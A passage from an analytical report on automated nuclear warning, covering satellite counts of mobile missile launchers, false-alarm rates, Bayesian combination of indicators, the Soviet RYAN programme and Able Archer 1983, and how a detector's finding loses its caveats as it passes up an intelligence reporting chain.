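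Software can count cars in a street more easily than it can count the launchers missing from a base. Most bases for Yars, Russia's road-mobile intercontinental missile, keep the launchers in garages, so software has to infer that a garage is empty from other signs, such as a launcher on a nearby road. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rare Look Inside a Russian ICBM Base* describes an exception near Novosibirsk, where the launchers stand in the open, usually under camouflage. The troops there sometimes mix in white covers well before any snow falls, and a program could easily mistake this for a change in the force.

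From the counts, the software works out a baseline for each site, usually an average and a typical spread. It then measures how far the latest count departs from the baseline. If x is today's count, m the average and s the standard deviation (a measure of spread), the simplest measure is

z = (x − m) / s.

If a garrison usually has two launchers out, with a standard deviation of 1.4, a day with six out gives a z of about 2.9. Someone also has to choose the value of z that triggers an alarm, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a detector's threshold.

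Counts can be useful even when the individual detections are poor. Van Etten (2024), in *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery*, tested a vehicle detector on images from Planet, the satellite company where he works. The detector's F1 score for parked cars was only 0.39, but its total was 3 per cent too high. Those figures imply that it missed or misplaced about six cars in ten and that false alarms offset the misses. With coarser images, which reveal only moving vehicles, the totals were within 15 per cent of the true count. Van Etten then counted moving vehicles in 280 square kilometres of Khartoum for two and a half months in 2023, and the daily numbers changed noticeably when civil war broke out there in mid-April.

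A war in the streets is easy to notice, though. The totals also agree only if misses and false alarms stay in balance. If every real vehicle left, false alarms would keep the count above zero.

The US military already monitors ships this way. Esri's *High Fidelity Insight from Medium Resolution Imagery* describes PISCES, a system that NGA and US Southern Command developed to learn routine patterns of activity at 60 port facilities in about 20 countries.

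### Change detection, tracking and anomaly detection

Change detection compares two images of the same place and marks the differences, such as a new trench or a missing vehicle. It needs only one earlier image, but it cannot show whether a difference is ordinary. For example, if a launcher is used for driver training every Tuesday, change detection would mark the activity every week.

Tracking one launcher from image to image requires images taken so close together in time that the software cannot confuse it with another truck. Even 50 radar images a day, the most that Lieber and Press calculated for North Korea's roads, would leave gaps of about half an hour. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 20 kilometres in that time and pass many other trucks.

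Anomaly detection compares the latest vehicle count at a site with the earlier ones and measures how unusual it is. It can learn to ignore a regular Tuesday training run, and it doesn't need to tell individual launchers apart. But every result depends on the baseline of normal activity, so a poor baseline produces false alarms even when the detector has counted every vehicle correctly.

### ASPEN and the argument for machine-first monitoring

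NGA's programme for this kind of warning is ASPEN, the Analytic Services Production Environment. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a five-year modernisation effort that began in May 2023, in response to a near tripling of the data reaching the agency's analysts. The work includes "monitoring known behaviors at known locations and searching for unknown behaviors at unknown locations". NGA says ASPEN will provide pattern-of-life analysis and anticipate events to get "left of launch", a military phrase for the time before a missile is fired, which is when strategic warning in the Cold War sense takes place. According to SpaceNews, ASPEN is meant to help analysts spot activity that might warrant notifying the White House or the Pentagon.

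Whitworth, then NGA's director, described the same approach in late 2024 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. He said that warning means establishing a baseline of behaviour and equipment, looking for change and then trying to predict it. His daily meeting with analysts always opened with the same chart, which showed what the agency did and did not know about possible nuclear escalation. He said that mobile targets were "still that hard".

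The following year he wanted to extend Maven from finding known objects to finding anomalies. His examples in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) were an adversary's truck in an unexpected place and a weapons facility that was suddenly very busy or idle. He described ASPEN as "only partially based on AI", so it is not a single program that raises alarms by itself. Neither he nor NGA's public description gives a false-alarm rate.

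Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, makes the fullest public case for automating this work in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). SCSP published the paper, but the views are her own. She wants machines to scan the images first by default, and analysts to justify any manual scanning. Her main argument is about volume and speed. Photo interpreters gave President Kennedy thirteen days to act on the missiles in Cuba, and she warns that the next crisis may take thirteen hours.

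Pierson's best example is Chinese monitoring of the South China Sea, where software establishes baselines for shipping and flags unusual loitering, changes of formation and new construction. In her view, the advantage comes from constant monitoring and doesn't require China to classify every vessel perfectly. Her argument is convincing for shipping, where a false alarm usually leads only to a second look, but the same tolerance for error is riskier at a missile base, where a false alarm could reach a president. Pierson gives no false-alarm rates, and she concedes that little doctrine exists for handling confidence scores and uncertainty.

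### What unclassified tests have measured

Public tests of this software at nuclear sites mostly cover construction or reactors. The South Korean company SI Analytics announced what seems to be the closest project to launcher monitoring, which is meant to flag abnormalities at North Korea's ballistic missile operating areas. The announcement, in SpaceWar, includes no results.

Moore, Chu and Zhu (2025), in *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data*, studied Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, where an underground centrifuge plant has been under construction since 2020. They used 335 images with ten-metre pixels, taken between December 2019 and July 2024. Their method divides the image into blocks and searches for dates when a small cluster of pixels starts to look different and stays different. Sharper reference images supported seven of the eight strongest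 changes, including a new access road and what was probably a concrete plant, but were inconclusive on the eighth.

Seven out of eight is a good result, but the test does not show how much construction the method missed. The strongest change is also less certain than it looks, because Moore and colleagues date it to 24 January 2022, the same month in which a change in how the satellites record their data shifted the brightness of every image. They corrected for the shift, and the reference images confirm that something was built, but those images are from December 2020 and 25 January 2022, so they cannot confirm the date to within a year. The method also examines stretches of at least 30 images, or about five months, so it is better suited to monitoring construction than to monitoring a crisis.

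At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, researchers put seismic and acoustic sensors 50 metres from a research reactor and trained several programs on a year of data. The Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022) reports that the programs could tell whether the reactor was on or off with 98 per cent accuracy. They were about 66 per cent accurate at detecting transitions between on and off and at estimating power levels. Transitions matter most for warning, and an adversary would not allow a rival to place sensors that close to its launchers.

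Los Alamos National Laboratory has run similar trials at its own facilities. Miller (2017) explains in *Exploring the Use of Activity Patterns for Smart Monitoring of Nuclear Facilities* that researchers struggle to find data for which they know what was really happening, so the laboratory used its own buildings, where it knows what happens. *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* (Rael, Casleton and colleagues, 2020) describes a later trial there that combined several kinds of data from a training facility. The trial distinguished the facility's modes of operation "with a rather high degree of confidence", but the published summary gives no error rate.

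Results from satellites can be much weaker. Beyond Parallel, a research project on Korea, examined 29 thermal satellite images of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. It found no significant pattern at the reactors and warned against relying on the method alone.

### Twenty-five alarms a month with nothing happening

Even a detector that counts perfectly will produce false warnings if the alarm rule is applied at enough sites. Suppose an agency watches 50 garrisons and gets one accurate count from each every day. On average, two launchers are absent from each garrison, perhaps for repairs or driver training. If launchers come and go independently of one another, the number absent roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k absences when the average is λ:

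P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The agency sets its alarm at six absent launchers, three times the average. With λ = 2, the chance of reaching that number is

P(6 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(5)] ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 per cent.

Any one garrison would set off the alarm about once every two months. But checking 50 garrisons daily for 30 days makes 1,500 checks, and 1.7 per cent of those is about 25 alarms a month. Raising the threshold to eight would cut that to fewer than two, but the software would then miss a real departure of seven launchers.

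The Poisson assumption is also too optimistic because missile units train together. In the table, the average is still two absent launchers and the alarm threshold is still six, but the launchers leave in groups.

| How launchers leave | Chance of an alarm per site per day | Alarms a month at 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.7% | 25 |
| In pairs | 8.0% | 120 |
| In threes | 14.4% | 216 |

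When launchers leave in threes, two groups out on the same day are enough to set off the alarm. The agency would have to raise the threshold from six to ten to bring the false-alarm rate back below 1.7 per cent. An agency with good records would notice the grouping and estimate the spread from the real counts instead of assuming a Poisson distribution.

Garrisons don't act independently either. In October 2026, Russia's defence ministry said that launchers from its mobile missile formations had gone out on patrol routes during a planned inspection, according to Vesti.ru's *РВСН вывели комплексы "Ярс" на маршруты боевого патрулирования, заявили в МО РФ*. One order can therefore empty garages at several bases on the same morning. An analyst who treated the 50 garrisons as independent would expect five or more alarms on the same day only about once in two years, but a single routine exercise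 could produce that many in any week, and on every day until the launchers returned.

### Exercises, seasons, extra images and old baselines

A baseline can be wrong because it is too short. One that covers eight months may not include an annual exercise or a major overhaul, and the software will flag the first one that occurs. Even at Oak Ridge, where the operators could explain every sound, the researchers said they needed to distinguish yearly maintenance from other activity. When someone replaced a noisy pump there, its sound disappeared from the recordings. Analysts watching a foreign missile base would have to guess why a familiar signal had stopped.

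Seasonal changes cause similar trouble. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2021) reported that construction and flood-control work at Yongbyon had resumed after a short pause, apparently because of freezing weather. A program with only an autumn baseline could flag both the pause and the return to work as abnormal. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would help, but three years of images include only three Januaries, which is very little data for estimating a normal range.

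A crisis also changes how often satellites take images. NGA plans a service that continuously offers its collection managers imaging options, partly in response to "dynamic events". Commercial operators use a method called tip and cue, in which a change in a coarse daily image prompts a more detailed image from another satellite. Planet says this can reduce false alarms. It probably does for a single doubtful object, because the second image may show that an apparent launcher is a tanker truck. Across a whole country, however, more images also reveal more of the ordinary activity that the agency used to miss.

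Suppose a garrison sends eight launchers out for training on two days every month. With one image a week, the agency catches such a day about once every three and a half months. If the agency switches to daily images during a crisis, it catches both days every month. Alarms from that garrison rise sevenfold although its behaviour has not changed, just when leaders are most inclined to see a threat.

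Dividing the number of alarms by the number of usable images removes much of this bias, but not all of it, because satellite coverage in a crisis tends to concentrate on places that already look suspicious. Extra passes may also come at hours the baseline doesn't cover. A garrison photographed at ten every morning for three years could look abnormally busy at six because that is when the convoys leave.

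The last problem is that agencies record most of their baselines in peacetime. Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, looked for warning signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in public data on the orbits of 2,544 Russian space objects. For each object they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds them. It makes larger errors when the data differ from those it was trained on, so a large error counts as an anomaly. The anomaly rate was 0.19 per cent in the six months from February to August 2021, 3.01 per cent in the six months before the invasion and 27.83 per cent in the two years after it.

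Kurtenbach and colleagues conclude that Russia's satellites behaved differently as war approached. Anomalies rose from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, while the number of observations rose by less than 5 per cent, so extra collection cannot explain the jump. But the training data end on 23 August and include the quiet six months used for comparison. A network usually reconstructs the data it trained on better than data it has never seen, so some increase in anomalies after that date was likely with or without an invasion. The much higher rate after the invasion could partly reflect a baseline that was going out of date as orbits drifted.

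One cluster of anomalies came mainly from an educational satellite built by a university in Samara. It was circling the Earth faster and faster just before the invasion, but small satellites also do this as they lose height and fall out of orbit. Repeating the procedure with a cut-off date in a year without an invasion would show how much of the increase is unrelated to war. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest military exercises as a further test.

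Continually updating the baseline would keep it current, but the software could then miss a gradual build-up. If an adversary sends out one more launcher every week, the extra launchers will become part of a baseline that is updated weekly. With a fixed baseline, the software would flag the build-up, but also every harmless change since the baseline was recorded. In a crisis it would probably flag almost everything, because both sides post more guards, cancel leave and move equipment. Leaders would learn little from these alarms, since they would already know it was no longer peacetime.

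### Unusual activity is not evidence of intent to attack

During the October 2026 exercise, Yars crews drove their launchers out, dispersed, changed field positions and practised crossing contaminated ground, according to Anadolu's *Rusya, Yars kıtalararası balistik füze sistemleriyle tatbikat yapıyor*. Crews would do much the same if they were preparing for a nuclear war, or if their commanders feared an attack and wanted to protect the missiles. Even with a perfect count of the launchers on the road, an analyst could not tell from the count which of the three was happening.

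Equipment can also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with the country watching it. ArcticToday's *Satellite imagery indicates air defence systems redeployed from Severodvinsk* (2026) reports that long-range air-defence launchers disappeared that summer from around Russia's main submarine-building yard. Nobody has established where they went, but one clue points to the war in Ukraine. In Open Nuclear Network's *Activity At 2nd North Korean Missile Site Indicates Possible Launch Preparations*, the analyst Melissa Hanham said she could see that a train had left the site, but not whether it had carried a civilian space rocket or a military missile.

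The chance that an alarm is real depends partly on the base rate, which here is how often an adversary prepares to attack. Ignoring it can make an alarm with a 1.7 per cent chance of occurring on an ordinary day sound like a 98.3 per cent chance that something is wrong. In the example with 50 garrisons, ordinary activity sets off about 3,000 alarms in ten years. If an adversary prepared to attack once in that time, and the software caught it with a single alarm, any given alarm would have about a one in 3,000 chance of being the real one.

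## How separate indicators are combined into an automated warning

An alarm with a one in 3,000 chance of being real is too weak to count as a warning, but several different signs on the same day might be enough, for example if launchers move out of their garages while the adversary's army cancels leave and its officials go into shelters. Early in the Cold War, intelligence services worked out by hand the basic methods for weighing such signs together, and software still uses much the same arithmetic.

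### Checklists and weighted scores

The simplest method is a checklist. In the early 1960s the National Indications Center, the US office responsible for strategic warning, kept a list of 123 things that the Soviet Union or its allies might do if they intended to go to war. *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a formerly secret study by Ramsey and Boerner, divides the list into 28 entries on intercontinental strike forces, 62 on general military activity and 33 on civilian life, such as factories switching to military goods.

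A checklist counts the indicators that have occurred without weighting them by importance. It can also fit almost any situation. The Center's list had one entry for more belligerent Soviet propaganda and another for a sudden shift to softer propaganda. Each entry makes sense alone, since an attacker might soften its propaganda to lull its victim, but together they cover most of a propaganda ministry's output.

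A weighted score gives each indicator a number. Ramsey and Boerner asked five people who knew warning work to rate 28 indicators against seven explanations, including a premeditated surprise attack, a pre-emptive attack, a limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The scale ran from −2 (strong evidence against the explanation) to +2 (strong evidence for it). The five raters agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on others, partly because they had understood the explanations differently.

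An analyst could add up the weights of the indicators that have occurred. Ramsey and Boerner instead averaged the ratings for eight indicators and had an IBM computer plot how far apart the seven explanations lay. As they expected, the explanations involving general war were far from limited and guerrilla war. Less obviously, moving bombers to forward bases counted as evidence for a limited war growing into a general one and against a pre-emptive strike, since a state planning to strike first would avoid such a visible step. The same observation can therefore raise the estimated likelihood of one kind of war and lower that of another, which a single overall danger score would hide.

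The two also listed flaws in their experiment. The judges had considered each indicator by itself, and the experiment did not account for how likely each one was to occur or be detected. A weighted score is therefore not a probability, and war is not necessarily twice as likely at a total of 14 as at a total of 7.

### The odds formula, and one error counted three times

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does give a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Each indicator has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the indicator is if the adversary is preparing to attack than if it is not. Then

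posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ,

where the prior odds are those before any indicator appeared and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The formula holds only if the indicators are independent given the hypothesis. In other words, among cases where an attack is coming, seeing one indicator must not make another more or less likely, and the same must be true among cases where no attack is coming.

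The formula is closely related to the weighted score. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ.

With logarithms to base 10, an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a weight of +1. The total starts from the logarithm of the prior odds, which is about −3 for a chance of 1 in 1,000, rather than from zero.

Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000 and three indicators appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds become

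(1/999) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1,

or a probability of about 50 per cent. Leaders would take that very seriously.

Now suppose that the three indicators were launchers on a forest road, an unusual number of vehicles outside a garrison, and movement along a known patrol route. Suppose also that software derived all three from a single image in which the detector had mistaken a convoy of tanker trucks for launchers. The second and third indicators repeat the first, so the evidence should count only once. This gives odds of 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1 per cent. Counting the same detection three times makes an attack look about fifty times as likely as it should. If somebody later realises that the vehicles are tanker trucks, the probability goes back to 1 in 1,000.

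The correct procedure is to work out each likelihood ratio on the assumption that the earlier indicators have already appeared. For the second indicator, E₂, that means

LR₂ = P(E₂ | E₁, attack) / P(E₂ | E₁, no attack).

If the first report automatically triggers the second, both probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio. To account for this, the software needs a record of which image each indicator came from.

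Such a record does not remove the problem, because accurate reports can also depend on one another. Suppose launchers leave, radio traffic rises and the army cancels leave, and separate sources report each event correctly. All three events always happen before an attack. Exercises also cause them, always together, on one ordinary day in ten, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. A program that assumed independence would calculate that all three occur on only one ordinary day in 1,000, and would again report a probability of 50 per cent when the correct figure is 1 per cent.

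The result also depends heavily on the likelihood ratios, which for nuclear attack are largely guesses. In the first example, the probability would be 11 per cent if the three ratios were 5 instead of 10, and 89 per cent if they were 20.

### Models that learn the weights

A learned model gets its weights from past cases rather than from experts. Engineers give a program many examples, each recording which indicators appeared and what happened next, and the program adjusts the weights until its output fits the recorded outcomes. Because it sets all the weights together, it can avoid counting two indicators in full when they usually occur together. Its output is typically a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases it scores at 0.1 turn out to be real.

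The method needs many examples of both outcomes. When there are no attacks to learn from, engineers can use anomaly detection instead, but it cannot distinguish an exercise from preparations for war.

*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues of how surveillance technology affects crises, uses the term "predictive" for tools that find anomalies in patterns of behaviour. It warns that such a tool may lead decision-makers to act early, by diplomacy or by force, even if it gives them no targets. It also describes a more modest use, in which satellites are directed to look at launch pads after a tool predicts that an adversary will soon fuel its missiles. The two uses differ less in the model than in whether anyone treats its output as a conclusion.

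### Operation RYAN's computer score and its list of signs

The main historical precedent is Operation RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), the Soviet search for signs of a Western first strike. RYAN had both a computer model that scored the balance of power and a list of signs for intelligence officers to watch for. Later accounts often treat the two as one system.

Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The government released most of the report in 2015. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model's database had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive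 in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, received monthly reports.

The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The experts regarded 40 as critical, and if the score fell below that, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

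The analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they based this score on Soviet weakness rather than on preparations for an attack. The data included the Soviet state budget, labour pool and currency reserves. A few bad years for the Soviet economy could therefore bring a warning closer even if American forces did nothing.

It is unclear how much the score influenced Soviet leaders. According to one passage in the board's report, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40, but the censor has removed the words that identified the source. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. It did suspect that a numerical answer appealed to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

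The list of signs is better documented, because copies survived in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces a translated collection of these files, including the KGB's catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It lists 292 indicators in five areas: politics, the military, the intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some were sensible, such as activity around the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others involved the White House parking lot and the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, to varying degrees.

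Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three authors, found no numerical weights in the files, no ranking of the indicators and no threshold total for predicting an attack. The catalogue was therefore an elaborate checklist. Jones, Blanton and Harper write in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) that the computer's 40,000 factors included indicators reported by agents abroad. But the board wrote that it did not know the individual elements, so it is uncertain whether a report from a KGB officer in London could have changed the score.

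The KGB knew that its list of warning signs had problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records what Lev Shapkin, a KGB general, said about them in East Berlin that August. He said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every sign on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs of preparations that an attacker could not skip. This is a serious difficulty for any checklist, because the most dangerous attack may need the least preparation.

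Shapkin also warned, citing Soviet experience, that computer projects could fail if their designers had not settled the mathematics and software first. (Jones and colleagues present the remark as a jibe by Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, but in Wolf's note the speaker is his Soviet guest.) By then the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them in a division created that July.

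### What the pressure to report did to the evidence

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers in May 1981 that the new US administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. Finding signs of preparations for a strike became the service's highest priority. In February 1983 headquarters sent its London station, and others in NATO countries, a standing order to look for these signs. The stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before.

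Reporting regularly even when an indicator is absent is good practice in principle, because an analyst needs to know how often it is absent to judge what its presence means. But the officers in London soon learned what Moscow wanted to hear. The station kept sending alarming material even though, according to the board, none of the political officers working on RYAN there believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken.

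In March 1984 the London station took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in southern England, and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the station had not used for over three years. That month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report about cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on Moscow's list of warning signs. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

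KGB stations customarily left out their specific sources, so officers in Moscow could not easily tell whether an urgent cable had begun as a newspaper story or whether two cables described the same event. This is the shared-error problem from the odds example, except that here people duplicated the evidence. The pressure also made each report worth less as evidence. If a station will send something alarming whether or not an attack is coming, its report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Moscow seems to have taken the reports at face value. The board described a cycle in which the leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which made them more anxious.

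Much of this detail probably comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. The Stasi files support his account of the programme's existence and methods, but they are mostly from later years and do not confirm the individual stories.

### Able Archer, November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union routinely monitored it. That year's exercise used new release procedures. In the messages that preceded it, the staff also moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had been at general alert throughout. Some US aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

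On 8 or 9 November Moscow sent a telegram telling KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a raised alert at US bases. Gordievsky says that no such alert existed, and that the telegram implied one possible explanation for it was the countdown to a first strike. Soviet and allied forces had begun preparing before the exercise started. They flew more than 36 intelligence flights and grounded other military aircraft from 4 to 10 November. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some units went to 30-minute readiness around the clock. The Soviet alert seems to have ended by 11 November.

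Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces in response. The board thought he was right but had acted on instinct, since nobody had told officers like him what changes in Soviet behaviour might mean. Washington knew even less, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the grounded aircraft until a week after the grounding began.

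The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, although it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. Soviet exercises always assumed that NATO would launch a surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre, so the fear fitted their own war plans. But US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation by the Soviet Union and its allies. History News Network lists other Soviet documents that suggest real fear, including a public statement later that November in which Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, said it was difficult to tell a NATO exercise from an attack.

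US intelligence concluded the opposite in 1984, judging in two formal estimates that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board objected mainly to the method. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and give it two weights, one for the chance that it was correct and another for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. An explanation with a 10 per cent chance of being right might then deserve more attention than one with a 60 per cent chance. The odds formula, like any model whose output is a probability, supplies only the first weight.

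### Historians who doubt that war was close

Historians still disagree about how dangerous November 1983 was. Nate Jones wrote in the subtitle of his 2016 book that the exercise almost triggered nuclear war, while Simon Miles titled his 2020 article "The War Scare that Wasn't". *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) cites both works.

Fischer now partly agrees with the doubters. He wrote the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), which ended with a section headed "The War Scare Was for Real". In his later comments on the Stasi files, he called himself the most culpable of those mesmerised by the stark tone of the KGB cables. He now thought the Soviets were nervous, but "not to the point of shaking in their boots". He cites a private conversation from May 1981, the month RYAN began, in which Andropov told the East German security minister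 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo two years later that he did not think the Americans would dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason. The last chairman of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, dismissed RYAN as "window dressing" that regularly reported that nobody was about to drop nuclear bombs.

The timing also counts against the more dramatic accounts, in which the system calculated in November 1983 that NATO was about to attack. The system was still unfinished then. In early October Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, said that the service was still working on the problem and had made no central decisions, according to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983). The division meant to watch the indicators around the clock did not exist until July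 1984.

This argument is convincing about the machinery but less so about Soviet fear. The KGB's London station had had its orders since February, and Soviet air force units did go on alert. Nobody has found the monthly RYAN report for November 1983, which might show what the KGB thought at the time. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), the report for November 1987, plainly describes that year's Able Archer as a staff exercise, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and relations were much better.

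No public document shows that the computer score or the list of indicators caused the Soviet alert. RYAN is better evidence that a warning system can distort its own inputs than that a computer nearly started a war.

### Current American systems

NORAD and US Northern Command began the Global Information Dominance Experiments in 2020. After the third experiment, in July 2021, General Glen VanHerck, who led both commands, described software that would monitor foreign bases against a baseline, down to the number of cars in a parking lot. He hoped it would give commanders days of notice instead of the hours or minutes they were used to. The KGB was interested in the White House parking lot for the same reason, but relied on officers to observe it in person.

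A newer project goes further in combining sources. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software that merges live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond to the request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The engine is intended for space and missile threats and is not a nuclear alert system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places it in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use a limited number of interceptors.

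The software must show or return information within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. It must provide both displays for human operators and machine-to-machine connections that feed automated command-and-control processes. Alerts must include confidence scores and be usable in a process that involves an analyst, one that a human only supervises, or one that runs automatically.

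Those speeds are reasonable for a missile in flight. DIU also wants the outputs to show their reasoning and the origin of their data, a feature RYAN lacked. This would let a user discover that three indicators came from one image, but the request does not require the software to correct its confidence scores for such overlaps, and a person with two seconds will not do it. DIU also asks for predictions of threatening behaviour, which are closer to strategic warning than to missile tracking and are hardly needed within five seconds.

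Confidence scores are harder to check for detecting preparations to launch a nuclear attack than for tracking missiles. Engineers can check missile-tracking scores against test launches and recent wars, because they know what was fired and when. DIU favours companies that can validate their models on representative test cases, but almost none exist for nuclear attack preparations.

### Why warning models can hardly be validated

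A warning model's recall is the share of real attack preparations it catches. This can't be measured yet, because no nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, since every day without attack preparations is a test. But a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a model works, because a model that never gave a warning would have no false alarms and, so far, no misses.

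Checking the stated probabilities takes an impractically long time. Suppose a model has given 30 separate warnings, each with a 10 per cent probability of attack, and no attack has followed. If the 10 per cent were correct, a run like that would have a chance of

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent,

which is just low enough to make the figure doubtful. At one serious warning a year, it would take 30 years to reach that point. If the model's warnings said 1 per cent, it would take about 300 warnings. Few models would survive unchanged for even a tenth of that time, and any major change to the software or to the adversary's forces would restart the count.

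The absence of an attack also doesn't prove that a warning was false, because the government may have prevented the attack by moving its forces or telephoning the adversary. Even decades of study may not settle whether a past warning was correct. The advisory board thought that Soviet forces in November 1983 were either preparing a surprise pre-emptive attack or quietly making sure that they could retaliate. An engineer building a training set from Cold War crises would have to label that week as one or the other, and the model would learn the engineer's interpretation.

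Developers therefore use substitutes, such as conventional wars. Ramsey and Boerner used Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War to check that their scheme could describe a real attack, but not to test whether their weights would have predicted it. The KGB apparently looked back to the Second World War, and Fischer suspects that the RYAN indicators drew on Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. Armies then needed weeks to mobilise, while missiles that are always ready do not. A model that performs well on conventional invasions could therefore miss a nuclear attack, or mistake conventional mobilisation for preparations to use nuclear weapons.

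Expert agreement is an even weaker test, because experts can all be wrong in the same way. Ramsey and Boerner considered their approach valid because the computer's plot matched their intuition about how the different kinds of war were related. But the computer used weights that experts had supplied, so the match showed only that the experts were fairly consistent.

DIU mentions synthetic data and simulation as another option. A simulated attack can show whether software works, how quickly it responds and whether it copes with missing data, but not whether a real adversary would behave as the simulation's designers imagined. Some of RYAN's indicators, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc would have prepared for war. If simulated attacks wrongly assumed that an adversary would prepare as the designers' own side would, a model trained on them would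 still score very well on similar simulations.

Parts of a warning system are easier to test than the whole. An agency could insert one false launcher into its own image archive, count how many indicators it triggers and see how far the final probability rises. In the worked example, one such mistake raised the probability from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. The test requires no real attack and would reveal double counting directly, but it would not show whether a likelihood ratio of 10 was correct.

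## How a machine's finding enters an all-source assessment

When a model wrongly marks an object in an image archive as a launcher, an imagery analyst normally decides first what the image shows. An all-source analyst then weighs that finding alongside other intelligence and writes a judgement, so a president rarely sees the model's original detection. Either analyst can catch the mistake. But both also shorten the finding as they pass it on, and they may leave out details that would have made a later reader doubt it.

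### From a box on an image to a written judgement

Suppose a detector marks a vehicle on a forest road and scores it 0.9 for "mobile launcher" and 0.07 for "tanker truck". The image is hazy, and the satellite took it at a slant. Because of a crisis, the agency has lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. The table shows how the finding might change as it moves up the reporting chain.

| Stage | What the next reader receives | What has dropped out |
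|---|---|---|
| Detector | A box, a score of 0.9, the time and the sensor | The score for "tanker truck", unless the software saves it |
| Imagery analyst | "Probable mobile launcher on forest road" | The score, the lower threshold, the haze and the slant |
| All-source analyst | "Launchers have probably begun to leave their garrison" | The fact that there was one vehicle and that software found it |
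| Summary for leaders | "The adversary is probably dispersing its missiles" | The possibility of an exercise |

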